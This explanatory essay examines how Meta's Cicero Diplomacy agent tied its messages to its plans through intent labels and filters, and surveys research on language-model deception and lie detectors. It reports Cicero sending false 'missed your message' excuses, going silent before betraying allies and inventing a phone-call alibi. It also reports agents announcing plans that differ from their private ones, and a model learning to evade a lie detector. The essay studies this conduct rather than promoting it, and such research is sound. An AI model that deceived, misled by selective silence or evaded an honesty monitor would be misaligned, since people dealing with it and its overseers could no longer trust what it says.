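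The dialogue model's messages are better evidence that the labels were useful. Two expert players, who also co-wrote the paper, judged messages for 126 situations without knowing which version of the model had written them. With intents as an input, 92.9% of the messages were consistent with the agent's plan, compared with 83.3% for a version that was given the state of the game but not the intent. The share consistent with the state of the game rose slightly, from 84.1% to 87.3%. The model with intents was also a little better at predicting what people had written in games not used in training, with a perplexity of 7.70 instead of 7.94 (lower is better).

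These ratings are for messages before any filtering, and about one in fourteen still did not match the plan. The experts chose the 126 situations because they were interesting, so the rates may differ in ordinary play.

### Lies and attacks that the method handles badly

The lie score only detects betrayals that players tend to protest about. A player who loses a supply centre to an ally may write an angry message, but may also stop talking to the traitor or stay friendly to avoid a second attack. If players usually respond to some kind of broken promise with silence, the scoring model learns to give a complaint a low probability. Those turns then remain in the "truthful" subset, where they train the intent model to associate promises with attacks. An insincere promise that the player ends up keeping does no damage, because the order is still a correct label for it.

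Honest players can also score highly, since people sometimes accuse others of lying after a mere misunderstanding or a surprise attack. Removing these turns wastes some data, though Meta had enough to spare. More seriously, attacks draw more complaints than quiet moves do, so the cut may leave the intent model with too few attacks to learn from. It might then label an openly hostile message with orders that are too peaceful. The formula could also remove honest conversations, because it gives each turn the score of its most aggrieved pair of players. If Italy deceives Turkey, a frank exchange between France and England in the same turn may be removed too.

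Even perfect labels can't supply messages that people never wrote. Bakhtin and colleagues report that when Cicero planned something hostile, its intents were sometimes unlike anything in the dialogue model's training data. A model's output is less predictable when its input is unfamiliar. Where the model does have examples to follow, most of them are about something else. In the invented example, only 5 of the 60 messages left under "F Bre–ENG" tell England about the move, so a model that imitates them will learn to write about other subjects.

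### Lies that the players labelled themselves

For *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Peskov and colleagues collected 12 games of Diplomacy in which players labelled their own messages as truthful or deceptive, so researchers don't have to guess who lied. The dataset contains 17,289 messages and also records whether recipients thought they were being lied to. In one exchange, Russia tells Turkey that it will move an army from Ukraine to Galicia and asks for support. Turkey sincerely agrees, but Russia labelled its own message a lie.

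The sender's label is evidence of sincerity, which the lie score can't provide. A French player who promises to stay out, means it and later changes their mind would label the promise as true, although the turn would probably get a high lie score. The lie score is therefore better suited to training an intent model, because it is based on whether the orders fit the words. Labels from players are also expensive to collect, and the records that Meta used contain about 750 times as many messages as Peskov and colleagues' dataset.

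Players labelled 842 of the messages, about 5%, as lies. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted these lies by type in *Should I Trust You?* Only 286 concerned moves, while 79 were false excuses, feigned loyalty or withheld information, and 459 were classed as "other". Labels made of orders are little help with most of these lies. For example, *PU-Lie* (2025) quotes a lie from the same dataset in which Italy tells another player, "I believe every single message I've sent you all game has been truth". No set of orders can show why that sentence is false, so a model could learn to write it whatever its intent.

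Meta removed 5% of turns, and a turn contains many messages, so the cut doesn't correspond to the 5% of messages that are lies. Cicero sent an average of 128 messages per game, or about eight per turn over a full game. If people wrote as often, and if lies about moves occurred at random in 1.7% of messages, the rate in Peskov and colleagues' data, about 12% of each player's turns would contain at least one. Lies probably cluster, which would lower that figure, and the two groups of players may differ. Still, the "truthful" subset probably contains a good number of lies about moves.

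A detector trained on labelled lies would have had trouble cleaning the data as well. Wongkamjan and colleagues built one for proposals, in which one player asks another to give certain orders and promises some in return. It uses Cicero's estimates of how good each outcome is for each player. Suppose the French player promises to stay out of the Channel and asks the English player to send the London fleet to the North Sea. Let ê and f̂ be the English and French orders in the proposal, e the orders that England would otherwise give, and f the orders that France might give instead of keeping its word. If u is the value of the outcome to England (E) or France (F), the detector calculates three quantities:

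- *bait*, what England gains by accepting if France is honest: u_E(ê, f̂) − u_E(e, f̂)
- *switch*, what England loses if it accepts and France breaks its word: u_E(ê, f̂) − u_E(ê, f)
- *edge*, what a dishonest France gains if England accepts: u_F(ê, f) − u_F(e, f)

A classifier combines these values with the text of the message. In a test on 1,000 messages that included 80 lies, it caught 19 of the lies and wrongly flagged one honest player, Germany, which could have profited by betraying Russia but kept its promise. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no proposal that the software could extract. Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model, caught over half the lies but flagged 45.5% of all the messages, including 412 true ones, so using it to clean a dataset would remove mostly honest messages.

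Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran their detector on the webDiplomacy games that Meta had used. It flagged 1.4% of the messages in their sample, and human reviewers agreed with 73% of its accusations, down from 95% in the first test. The reviewers had no labels from the players, so they could only check whether a sender's orders matched the sender's promises, not whether the sender had been sincere.

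Any detector misses some lies, so treating every message it passes as honest is risky. *PU-Lie* addresses this with *positive-unlabelled learning*, which treats only the known lies as reliably labelled and the other messages as a mixture of truths and lies. Meta's procedure does not allow for this uncertainty and trains the intent model equally on every turn that passes the filter.

### Game data with labels built in

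Several datasets from 2025 and 2026 avoid the need to guess because their designers settle what counts as deceptive before or while the players write. In one game from *The Point of No Return* (2026), a language model plays a seller with a private list of problems. When a buyer asks about one of them, the seller writes a reply and picks an action, either "disclose" or "conceal". The game labels the reply honest or deceptive based on the action, so no one has to interpret the text. But the label is correct only if the reply matches the action. If a seller picked "conceal" but revealed the problem in its reply, the game would still label the reply deceptive.

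*AVCORP* (2026) uses Avalon, a game in which a few players secretly belong to the evil side. The researchers began with 25 human-annotated games and generated 975 more samples of discussion. For each new sample, they assigned every player a tactic before GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a version of the discussion to fit. Each version was checked against a list of criteria, including whether the words matched the tactics. Cicero similarly writes messages from a plan. This approach avoids having to infer a person's intentions from a finished conversation, but the lies in such data are written by language models on request and may differ from the lies people tell to win.

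In the party game Werewolf, every player has a role card, so the rules can determine whether many statements are true. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025) bases its labels on the rules. In the version it studies, other players' actions during the night can change someone's role, so a player may sincerely claim a role they no longer have. The label then shows that the statement is false but not that the player lied.

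When labels are uncertain, researchers can keep only the clearest cases. *Telling FIBS* (2026) gathers falsehoods from many settings, including games of social deception that a model plays against itself, and uses several automated judges to check each example. Its filters discard a large fraction of the data, and the researchers informally estimate that this cuts the share of wrong labels from about 6% to less than 2%. Meta discarded far less data, but its intent model needed less precision because it only had to learn what players usually do after saying a certain thing.

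These four projects produce material for studying or detecting deception, and none of them trains an agent to describe its own plans. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) does try to make the speaker more honest, including when bargaining over items, but it uses reinforcement learning and does not change the labels of existing messages. Lie detectors can help label the data for that kind of training. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that the resulting model may become honest or may learn to evade the detector, depending partly on how many lies the detector catches. Cicero's lie score carried little risk of teaching evasion because it was applied to people's messages from finished games, which they could no longer change to get a better score.

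## Tying each message to the current plan

During a game, Cicero's planner supplies the orders that the dialogue model writes about. A message's sincerity depends on whether Cicero would submit those orders and how closely the dialogue model keeps to them.

### One planned action

The planner predicts the other players' actions as probabilities. For example, it might give England a 60% chance of sending the London fleet into the Channel and a 40% chance of sending it to the North Sea. A planner could also assign probabilities to Cicero's own moves and choose among them at random, which is good play in games like poker because it makes a player hard to predict. But Cicero could then say nothing definite about its move that matched a plan. Suppose it plays France and will choose at random when orders are due, with a 60% chance of entering the Channel. If it promised England to stay out, it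 would break the promise 60% of the time, and if it said it would enter, the statement would be false 40% of the time.

Cicero's planner therefore settles on one action. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives the reason as "to avoid inconsistency between dialogue and behavior". The planner gives a small bonus to actions that people tend to play after similar conversations. It also always considers at least one action that the current conversation suggests, so that it doesn't overlook a move the players have just discussed. Unless it replans, Cicero submits the chosen action and bases its messages to all six other players on it.

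The difference from pure imitation shows up in a formula. The researchers trained a second model, the *imitation intent model*, to predict which intent a human player's next message would express. If z stands for an intent, the probability that a human player sends a given message is

P(message | situation) = ∑_z P(message | situation, z) × P(z | situation).

The dialogue model supplies the first factor and the imitation intent model the second. A program that drew z at random from the imitation intent model would write about peaceful moves as often as people do, even on turns when it was about to attack. Cicero instead sets z to its planned action, so what people usually say in that position affects the wording but doesn't determine which French orders the message is about.

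Bakhtin and colleagues show the effect in a position where Cicero plays England. When the intent is to convoy an army to Belgium, Cicero sends France the message "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?" When the intent is to convoy the army to Norway and also move against Russia in the Barents Sea, it sends Germany a message describing both moves. It sends Russia only a question about whether Russia would object to an English army in Norway. The question is consistent with the plan but omits the move that threatens Russia.

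The planner chooses actions only for the current turn. For the later orders in the intent, Cicero uses the imitation intent model's most likely prediction, given the current plan. Brown and colleagues did this to save time and because the board will probably have changed by then. So if Cicero writes, "I'll support you into Munich next spring," the promise is based on a prediction of what a human player would do, and the planner has not chosen to give that support.

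### The recipient's half of the intent

An intent also contains orders for the player who will read the message. Cicero chooses which orders to ask for, but that player decides which ones to give.

Cicero first lists likely actions for the recipient. To make the list, an action must be at least a tenth as probable as the most likely action under each of two predictions. The first comes from the planner, which gives weight both to what the recipient will probably do after the conversation and to what would be good for them, so Cicero can suggest a better move than the recipient had in mind. The second comes from the imitation intent model, which favours what a person might propose in that position. Without this second requirement, the dialogue model would sometimes have to write about proposals unlike any in its training data. From the list, Cicero picks the action with the highest expected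 score for itself, assuming that it plays its own planned action. If the list is empty, it uses the imitation intent model's most likely prediction.

Take the earlier example in which France wants to attack Burgundy from Marseilles and England has an army in Picardy. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| English action | Planner's probability | Imitation probability | Likely under both? | Cicero's expected score |
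|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army moves to Belgium | 50% | 40% | Yes | 16% |
| Army holds | 30% | 28% | Yes | 17% |
| Army supports the attack on Burgundy | 15% | 25% | Yes | 20% |
| Army supports the attack and the English fleet leaves the Channel | 1% | 2% | No | 23% |

The cut-offs are 5% for the planner's prediction and 4% for the imitation model's. They exclude the last action, even though Cicero would gain most from it. Of the other three, the support order is best for Cicero, so it goes into the intent. Meta gives an example of a message that such an intent might produce: "Hi England! Are you willing to support me into Burgundy this turn?"

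In this example, the planner predicts that England will probably not give the support. The English half of the intent is a request, so a question suits it. If the dialogue model wrote "Glad you're supporting me into Burgundy", the message would fit the intent but misrepresent the planner's prediction. Matching a message to an intent therefore makes it sincere only about Cicero's own moves.

### How often the drafts fit the plan

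The dialogue model can still write something that doesn't fit, since it chooses its words partly at random from the likelier ones. The expert ratings from the last section show how much the intents help. Converted into numbers of messages out of 126, they are:

| What the dialogue model receives | Fits the agent's plan | Fits the state of the game | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 96 (76.2%) | 78 (61.9%) | 26 (20.6%) |
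| Conversation and game state | 105 (83.3%) | 106 (84.1%) | 37 (29.4%) |
| Conversation, game state and intent | 117 (92.9%) | 110 (87.3%) | 47 (37.3%) |

Adding the intent cut the number of messages that didn't fit the plan from 21 to 9. Even the language model on its own did fairly well, probably because many messages, such as "How are you thinking Germany is gonna open?", name no move and so fit almost any plan.

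The raters were authors who had hand-picked the situations, but they didn't know which version wrote each message, so the comparison between versions is more trustworthy than the rates themselves. With so few situations, a measured rate of 92.9% is compatible with a true rate from about 87% to 96%.

### Blocking drafts that contradict the plan

Before Cicero sends a message, an *intent-correspondence filter* compares two predictions of what Cicero will do. A model trained on human games estimates the probability of Cicero's planned action from the board and the conversation so far, and then again with the draft message added to the conversation. If a is the planned action, s the state of the game, D the conversation and m the draft, the filter calculates

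Δ = P(a | s, D + m) − P(a | s, D)

and blocks the draft if Δ is below −0.005.

Suppose Cicero plans to enter the Channel, and the model initially gives that action a probability of 12%. After the draft "I'll keep my fleet out of the Channel," the probability drops to 3%. Δ is −0.09, so the filter blocks the message. "Are you still planning to take Belgium?" might lower the probability only to 11.8%, which is within the limit. "Let's both focus on Germany this year" might lower it to 10%, because players who propose an alliance attack less often, and the filter would block that too. The filter can therefore catch some deceptions that name no move, which is hard for software that compares stated moves with orders. An open announcement of the attack would raise the probability and pass this filter, but a separate filter, which estimates how much a message would hurt Cicero's position, might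 still block it.

Like the labelling, this method depends on people usually keeping their promises, since otherwise a promise to stay out would hardly lower the predicted probability of an attack. Another weakness is that the threshold is fixed. If it is an absolute difference in probability, a planned action that starts below 0.5% can't reach it, because a probability of 0.4%, for example, can fall by only 0.4 percentage points. Even a message flatly denying the plan would then get through. A single action can easily be that unlikely because it covers all of a player's units, especially if it includes a surprise attack.

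Brown and colleagues set the threshold using 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of the agent played against people. Annotators had found that 20 of the messages contradicted their intents. If one picks a contradictory message and a sound one at random, the filter gives the contradictory message the lower score 78% of the time (an AUC of 78%, where guessing would achieve 50%). At the chosen threshold it caught 65% of the contradictory messages and blocked 24% of the others. In numbers of messages, that is approximately:

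| | Contradicts the intent | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 13 | 238 | 251 |
| Passed | 7 | 755 | 762 |
| Total | 20 | 993 | 1,013 |

The filter reduces contradictory messages from 2.0% of the drafts to 0.9% of the messages that pass. About 19 of every 20 blocked messages were sound, but this matters less because the dialogue model can write another draft. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed five games of self-play agreed that most of the blocked messages were not clear contradictions, but thought the rest of the conversation was better without them and called some "generic waffle". The researchers found no case in which the filter had blocked a contradiction that would have helped Cicero.

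In Cicero's live games, the filter blocked 18.78% of the generated messages. If 0.9% of the messages that got through contradicted the plan, as in the calibration games, then just under 50 of the 5,277 messages Cicero sent were contradictions, or a little more than one per game. This estimate is rough because the 65% comes from only 20 messages, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The researchers also chose the threshold using those same messages, which tends to inflate the result.

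The filter removes a certain share of contradictions, so the number that remain depends on how many the dialogue model writes. If 7% of drafts contradict the plan, as in the experts' ratings, about 3% of the messages that pass a filter with the same error rates will also contradict it. In the earlier invented example, 40% of the messages from a model trained on badly labelled data denied a planned attack. The same filter would still leave about 23%. The filter works well for Cicero mainly because the intents already make most drafts sincere. It would help much less if the dialogue model often contradicted the plan.

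A program that negotiates in a fixed code can check its plan against an agreement more reliably, because it can look up exactly which actions the agreement allows. A program that uses free text first has to work out what a message implies, and Cicero relies on a learned prediction for that.

Sixteen further classifiers block nonsense, including some contradictions. The researchers trained them to tell human messages from altered ones, which they made by swapping place names, having a model fill in blanks in sentences with words like "can't" and "won't", and deleting up to three earlier messages so that a reply no longer followed from the conversation. The classifiers can catch a draft that reverses what Cicero has just agreed to or names the wrong region. Together they detected 83% of the nonsense in a set of 362 messages and blocked 53% of drafts in the tournament games. They are less suited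 to catching a well-written lie, because human players wrote many of those and the classifiers learned to accept human messages.

### When one model writes both the plan and the message

Language-model agents, such as those Duffy and colleagues tested in Diplomacy, usually have no separate planner, so researchers who want to know an agent's plan have to ask it to write the plan down privately first.

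*Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents' offers matched their private plans. Two agents bargained over matters such as the rent in a tenancy agreement. Before each public message, an agent wrote a private "mental note" listing the offers it would accept. An offer was *internally faithful* if it stayed within that list. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob are dividing a pizza. If Alice's note says she needs at least four slices, an offer to take three is unfaithful. When the models negotiated against copies of themselves, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.91 out of 1 for faithfulness, Cohere's Command 0.85, and Claude 2 and Google's chat-bison 0.79. Against other models, the scores ranged from 0.83 to 0.90.

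These scores measure carelessness more than dishonesty. An agent that offers more than its own note allows hurts itself. If Alice would accept four slices but tells Bob she can't take fewer than six, she is bluffing. The test doesn't count this bluff because six slices are acceptable to her.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, come closer to testing sincerity. Their earlier experiments assigned each player an announcement, but here the models write their own. In each round, a model privately states the action it intends to take, announces an action to the group, sees the other announcements and then makes its final choice. An announcement that differs from the private plan is insincere in the sense used here. The following table shows how often this happened when five copies of the same model played together for ten rounds, calculated from the paper's breakdown of the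 results:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.6% | 26.2% | 98.6% |
| El Farol Bar | 21.0% | 49.0% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 45.2% | 57.3% | 2.8% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 19.7% | 28.7% | 58.2% |
| Public Goods | 27.2% | 21.0% | 83.4% |
| Weakest Link | 16.3% | 0.0% | 20.9% |

In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is always the better choice for the person who orders it, but everyone earns more if all five order cheap ones. A diner loses nothing by promising to order cheaply and then breaking the promise. In Weakest Link, each player chooses an effort level and the lowest one determines everybody's reward, so the players gain from knowing one another's real choices. Claude Opus 4.6 announced its plan truthfully every time in that game. Self-interest doesn't explain all the results,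 because the Llama agents in the Diner's Dilemma mostly announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which didn't exploit the other diners.

The prompts probably contributed to these rates. In the private stage, the model has to give its intended action and, separately, what it will say in public, which suggests that the two may differ. It is also instructed to maximise its outcome. The model's input includes the private plan when it writes its announcement, just as the input to Cicero's dialogue model includes the intent. But Cicero's model had learned to describe the orders it was given, whereas the general models were free to hide the plan.

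It is also unclear how closely the written plan is related to the choice that follows. Shi and colleagues warn that the plan is generated text and may not reflect the computation behind the model's decision. They therefore call a deception premeditated only in the sense that it appears in the model's own plan. Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, are more cautious. In their game, one of four agents learns which room is deadly and can warn the others or keep quiet. Each agent fills in a private-thoughts field next to its public messages, but the researchers ignore this field when they classify an agent's behaviour, because the model writes it on request and knows that it is being recorded. They rely instead on the messages, the agent's choice of room and what the informed agent had been told about the danger. This method can identify a lie about which room is deadly, but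 there is no comparable fact against which to check a lie about what the agent is going to do.

Poker can be used to test how closely written reasoning matches an action when there is nobody to deceive. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models reason about a hand, state a decision and then submit an action. When the models wrote the decision on a separate labelled line, the action contradicted it only 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When software extracted the decision from ordinary prose, the apparent rate was 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini. Most of these contradictions were extraction errors. A sentence like "I could call here, but raising is stronger" mentions two actions, and the software often picked the wrong one. The same error could easily inflate a count of broken promises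 taken from free-text messages.

The low rates suggest that a model can carry out a decision it has just written down in a definite form. They are weak evidence about whether models keep promises. The players exchanged no messages, so a model had no one to mislead, and each model wrote its decision and action in the same response, so it had no time to change its plan.

The step from reasoning to decision was less reliable. Wang asked the models to write down their *equity* (their estimated share of the pot), the *pot odds* (the share they would need to justify a call) and the rule for combining the two, and then a decision. In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. Under the rule it had just written, it should have raised if equity exceeded pot odds by more than 0.05, but it called, explaining that its hand was only marginally strong. Errors of this kind made up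 33.4% of the Haiku errors that Wang could interpret, compared with 8.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Of Haiku's, 99.5% were too cautious, and telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut them from 13.9% to 6.8% of all its decisions. So a model's stated decision predicts its action well, but a reader who inferred the decision from the reasoning alone would sometimes be wrong.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for a similar gap inside three open-weight models. They trained *linear probes*, simple statistical models that estimate a hidden fact about the game, such as an opponent's card, from the numbers a language model computes before it chooses an action. In four of five tests, the probes were more accurate than the model's own answers about the same fact. The models also used this information poorly, since playing the best response to the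 probes' estimates would have raised their payoffs in about 95% of games. These results show that a model's written account can leave out information the model has already computed. They don't show that a written plan is false, because the probes read information about opponents rather than the models' own plans.

In the same experiments, beliefs that the researchers put into the prompt influenced the models' actions more than beliefs that were only present internally, although neither led to consistently better play. A plan that an agent writes and then rereads before giving its orders may likewise have more influence than one it never states. But the agent still makes a new choice when it gives its orders, whereas Cicero submits the action its planner last computed.

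## Silence, excuses and other statements outside the plan

An agent that always states its plan tells its victims where it will attack. If Cicero, playing France, tells England that it plans to move into the English Channel, England can order its London fleet there too, and then neither fleet gets in. Bakhtin and colleagues compare the problem to rock-paper-scissors, where a player should not reveal that they are about to play rock.

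In Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*, Noam Brown, one of Cicero's developers, recalls that early versions were more openly deceptive and played poorly, and that filters against lying improved their results. The finished agent was meant to be truthful whenever it described its orders. Brown says it will still "strategically leave out information", such as the parts of its plan that involve attacking the player it is writing to.

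### Scoring drafts by their effect

Cicero's *value-based filter* estimates how each draft message would affect its score. The dialogue model writes eight drafts, and the program does the following for each one:

1. It adds the draft to the conversation and predicts, from human games, what the recipient would then do.
2. The planner adjusts that prediction to allow for the recipient's own interests.
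3. The program calculates how well Cicero's planned action would do against the adjusted prediction.

If a is Cicero's planned action, b an action the recipient might take, s the state of the game, D the conversation and u Cicero's expected score, the value of a draft m is

V(m) = ∑_b P(b | s, D + m) × u(a, b).

In the Channel example, suppose Cicero can expect a score of 16% if the London fleet goes to the North Sea but only 12% if it goes to the Channel. With invented probabilities, four of the drafts might compare like this:

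| Draft to England | Chance that the London fleet goes to the Channel | Cicero's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm taking the Channel this turn." | 70% | 13.2% |
| "Would a French fleet in the Channel bother you?" | 50% | 14.0% |
| "Are you going for Belgium?" | 25% | 15.0% |
| "I'll keep my fleet out of the Channel." | 10% | 15.6% |

The second step keeps the filter from overrating unrealistic requests. If a draft asks the English player to do something plainly foolish, the planner predicts a refusal, so the request adds little to the draft's score. The calculation also assumes that the English player doesn't know Cicero's orders, so a message can change the score only by changing what that player is likely to do.

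The filter applies only when the choice of message matters. The scores of the best and worst of the eight drafts must differ by at least 0.007 points, on a scale where the whole game is worth 1 and an average player gets 0.143, or by a factor of at least 1.1. The second condition matters only in weak positions, where the worst draft scores less than 0.07. Bakhtin and colleagues set these limits so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time. When it does, Cicero discards the three lowest-scoring drafts and picks one of the other five at random. The researchers chose this over always sending the highest-scoring draft because they wanted to prevent the worst blunders without restricting the dialogue too much.

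In a test of the filter, Diplomacy experts compared pairs of kept and discarded messages from 127 situations. When they preferred one of the two, they chose the kept message 62% of the time, which is better than chance but not by much. Even if every situation produced a preference, the true rate could be from about 53% to 70%. The experts were also judging which message was better, so their choices don't show which was more honest.

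The calculation does not consider whether a message is true. The false promise scores highest in the table, and only the intent-correspondence filter, which checks drafts against the plan, can block it. That filter tends to remove denials of the attack, and the other filter tends to remove announcements of it, so the remaining messages are mostly about something else, such as Belgium.

### Silence before an attack

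Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop Cicero, said in *AI Finds A Way* in August 2026 that Cicero stopped writing to a player once it had decided to turn on them or do something else they would resent. It drafted messages that were honest about its intentions, and the value-based filter rejected them all. For the same reason, Cicero sometimes did not reply to an ally who had turned down its proposal and suggested a plan that was worse for Cicero.

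The value-based filter can't produce this silence alone if it works as Bakhtin and colleagues describe, because it always leaves at least five of the eight drafts. Suppose that drafts announcing the attack always score lowest. The chance that Cicero sends one then depends on how many of the eight there are:

| Drafts announcing the attack | Chance of sending one without the filter | Chance with the filter |
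|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 25% | 0% |
| 4 of 8 | 50% | 20% |
| 6 of 8 | 75% | 60% |
| 8 of 8 | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, all eight drafts reveal about the same amount, so their values hardly differ and the filter may not apply. Zijlstra may be remembering an earlier version, or the combined effect of several filters. The nonsense classifiers alone blocked about half of Cicero's drafts. Another rule blocked the first message to a player in a turn if it had fewer than 20 characters, so Cicero couldn't send "Good luck!" in place of the blocked drafts.

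A separate model, trained on the timing of people's messages, predicted whether a player in Cicero's position would write to a given recipient. This model did not receive Cicero's intents, so it couldn't hold back a message because of a secret attack. But the researchers added a rule that did use them. If Cicero's first plan for the turn had it and another player supporting or convoying each other's units, or attacking a common opponent, Cicero would try to send that player at least one message. After the first two game years, players it planned to attack had no such guarantee. So even without any filtering, these rules favored messages to partners over messages to targets.

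Andrew Goff, another expert player on the project, remembers Cicero as more forthcoming. In Vice's *Meta’s Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, he says that it did not volunteer information but would usually answer a specific question honestly. He and Zijlstra agree that Cicero rarely warned its victims, but they differ on what happened when a victim asked, and neither gives a count. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, written by an outside reader, also observes that Cicero can stop communicating with a player altogether.

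Goff also doubts that warnings hurt Cicero much. As the agent became more truthful, it more often told players that it was about to attack them, but it performed better. Goff argues that victims don't know whether to believe an attacker who tells them its moves, but will believe its later promise of peace if it has told them the truth before. Both can be true if victims ignore the warning at the time and remember it afterwards. But if they start to believe the warnings, they can defend themselves, and the information leak that worried Bakhtin and colleagues becomes a problem again.

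The value-based filter accounted for the harm an honest warning could do to Cicero's position in the current turn, but not for any trust the warning might earn. As Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge, Cicero modeled only how dialogue would affect the players' actions that turn, not how it would affect a relationship over the rest of the game. The filter therefore probably discarded some honest messages that would have helped Cicero later.

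### The apology on the next turn

When Cicero was still working with a player but had made a move the player would dislike, it often broke its silence with an excuse. Zijlstra recalls that it would start the next turn with something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time" and add that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Players often accepted this as an understandable mistake and kept working with Cicero, which by then had a much better position. The excuse worked less well if Cicero used it repeatedly on the same player.

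Both parts of the excuse were usually false. Cicero replanned every time it received a message, so it had normally processed the ally's proposal and still chosen its own orders. The exception would be a message that arrived too late for Cicero to finish replanning.

Zijlstra suggests that Cicero learned the excuse from its training data, because people often say this after a silence. Jonathan May, who worked on the study of Cicero by Wongkamjan and colleagues, claims more broadly in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero's messages are things Diplomacy players have said before and do not reflect what it is doing. That is too broad for messages about the current turn's orders, which the intents do influence, but it fits the excuse well. The excuse may well have been true when a person wrote it, but Cicero repeated it in similar situations where it was false.

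None of the filters was designed to catch such an excuse:

- The intent-correspondence filter lets an apology to an ally through because it makes friendly orders more likely, and these are what Cicero is planning.
- The value-based filter favours messages that keep the ally cooperative. "I read your message and preferred my own plan" would probably score worse than the apology.
- One of the nonsense classifiers deals specifically with explanations. The researchers trained it to tell people's explanations from those of a weaker language model, which completed phrases such as "I moved to the English Channel because...". A false excuse that sounds like one a person would give can easily pass.

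### Claims that no order can contradict

Intents contain only orders, but Bakhtin and colleagues note that players also talk about things such as general goodwill, whether other players can be trusted and what those players might be planning. Cicero can make false statements about any of these without contradicting its plan.

Claims about the past are one kind of statement outside the plan. The apology, for example, concerns the previous turn, for which the orders are already final. In a December 2022 Reddit Q&A, Cicero's team, posting as MetaAI_Official, said the models usually had access to only a few turns of dialogue. If a player asked about an agreement from three game years earlier, the dialogue model might have had to answer without access to that conversation.

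Cicero's intents don't include reasons either, so the dialogue model received the chosen orders without any explanation. If Cicero enters the Channel and tells England that it feared an English attack, the planner may or may not have predicted one. Bakhtin and colleagues list explanations among the things their intents could not control.

Lies about third parties can be especially effective. In *Repeating What You Never Heard*, a magazine article about a game of Diplomacy by post, Berch points out that players distrust what others say about themselves because it is self-serving, but a lie about somebody else avoids that suspicion. Berch was playing France and wanted to spoil any relationship between England and Germany. If Cicero, playing France, told England, "Germany says he's coming for you," the message could fit its intent perfectly whether or not Germany had said it. Bakhtin and colleagues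 considered adding third parties' actions to the intents but decided against it because richer intents are harder to label in human messages, harder for the planner to choose, and more likely to give the dialogue model unfamiliar input.

Cicero could also say false things about itself. Park and colleagues describe a game in which its computer system failed for ten minutes. When Cicero came back, a human player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a "bald-faced lie" and suggest that the lie may have helped Cicero by making the player trust it more as a fellow human.

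The statement was false, but it is weak evidence of a strategy. Players in online games often ask why someone was away, and a phone call is a common answer. The dialogue model's input included the time since the last message but didn't mention the system failure, so the model lacked the information to give the true reason. The missed-message apology is worse in that respect, because the message Cicero said it hadn't seen was in its input. The players also didn't know they were playing against a program, so any ordinary answer about where Cicero had been would have supported their belief that it was a person.

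The researchers knew that the model invented personal details. Players in the training data often chatted about their lives, other games and problems with the website, and Cicero had no facts about these topics. They read messages from games that Cicero played against itself, marked the invented details and compiled a list of about 100 words and phrases to block, including "timezone", "previous game" and "internet". Other rules blocked common names, email addresses and web links.

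A list like this filters by topic, so it blocks true remarks about the internet and lets through any false claim that uses other words. The apology for a missed message is almost impossible to block this way, because it uses words that players need in honest messages. To catch it, a filter would have to compare the claim with a record of which messages Cicero had received and when. The program had such a record, and checking this one kind of claim against it seems feasible. Claims about motives would be much harder to check, because the planner outputs no reasons to compare them with.

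### Discretion or deception

If the apology is a fair test, Vice is wrong to report that Cicero "does not lie". The silences are harder to judge, because a player who says nothing has made no false statement.

One defence of silence is that no player owes the others their plans. All seven players know that attacks are part of the game and that everybody keeps secrets. If Cicero, playing France, has promised England nothing and says nothing about the Channel, the English player has to judge the risk from the board, as in a game without talk. The rock-paper-scissors comparison supports this view, and Brown took a similar position in the Reddit session, writing that Cicero might "strategically withhold details of its plans" from a player it was going to attack.

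Silence often carries information in Diplomacy, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, where players have no alliances and no reason to tell each other anything. Suppose that in 100 similar turns, a French player stays out of the Channel 70 times and enters it 30 times. On 56 of the 70 peaceful turns, the player truthfully tells England that the fleet will stay out. On the other 14, and on all 30 hostile turns, the player doesn't mention the Channel. Everything the player says about the Channel is true, but the fleet enters it on 30 of the 44 silent turns, or 68%.

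An English player who knows this habit can treat silence as a warning and guard the Channel, while one who doesn't may still think the risk is 30%. Selecting which truths to tell therefore misleads mainly those who don't know how the speaker selects them. Cicero's opponents could not see usernames during a game, so they had little chance to learn its habits from one game to the next. Silence also had many innocent explanations, since players had only five minutes to talk to six people.

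The definition of deception tested by Sahbane and colleagues also covers silence. Intention is judged by what the agent would do if the outcome were guaranteed. In the Channel example, suppose the London fleet were certain to go to the North Sea whatever Cicero wrote. Every draft would then have a value of 16%, and the filter would have no basis for discarding the announcement. When the filter does discard it, the cause is how the English player would respond, which meets the condition of intention. If the English player acts as though the Channel were safe, they also have a false belief that Cicero does not share.

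People disagree about whether the silence caused the English player's decision because they compare it with different alternatives. Those who regard withholding as deception compare it with an honest warning, which might have kept the London fleet at home. The silence changed nothing compared with a game in which France and England never talk, which is the comparison used by people who regard withholding as discretion.

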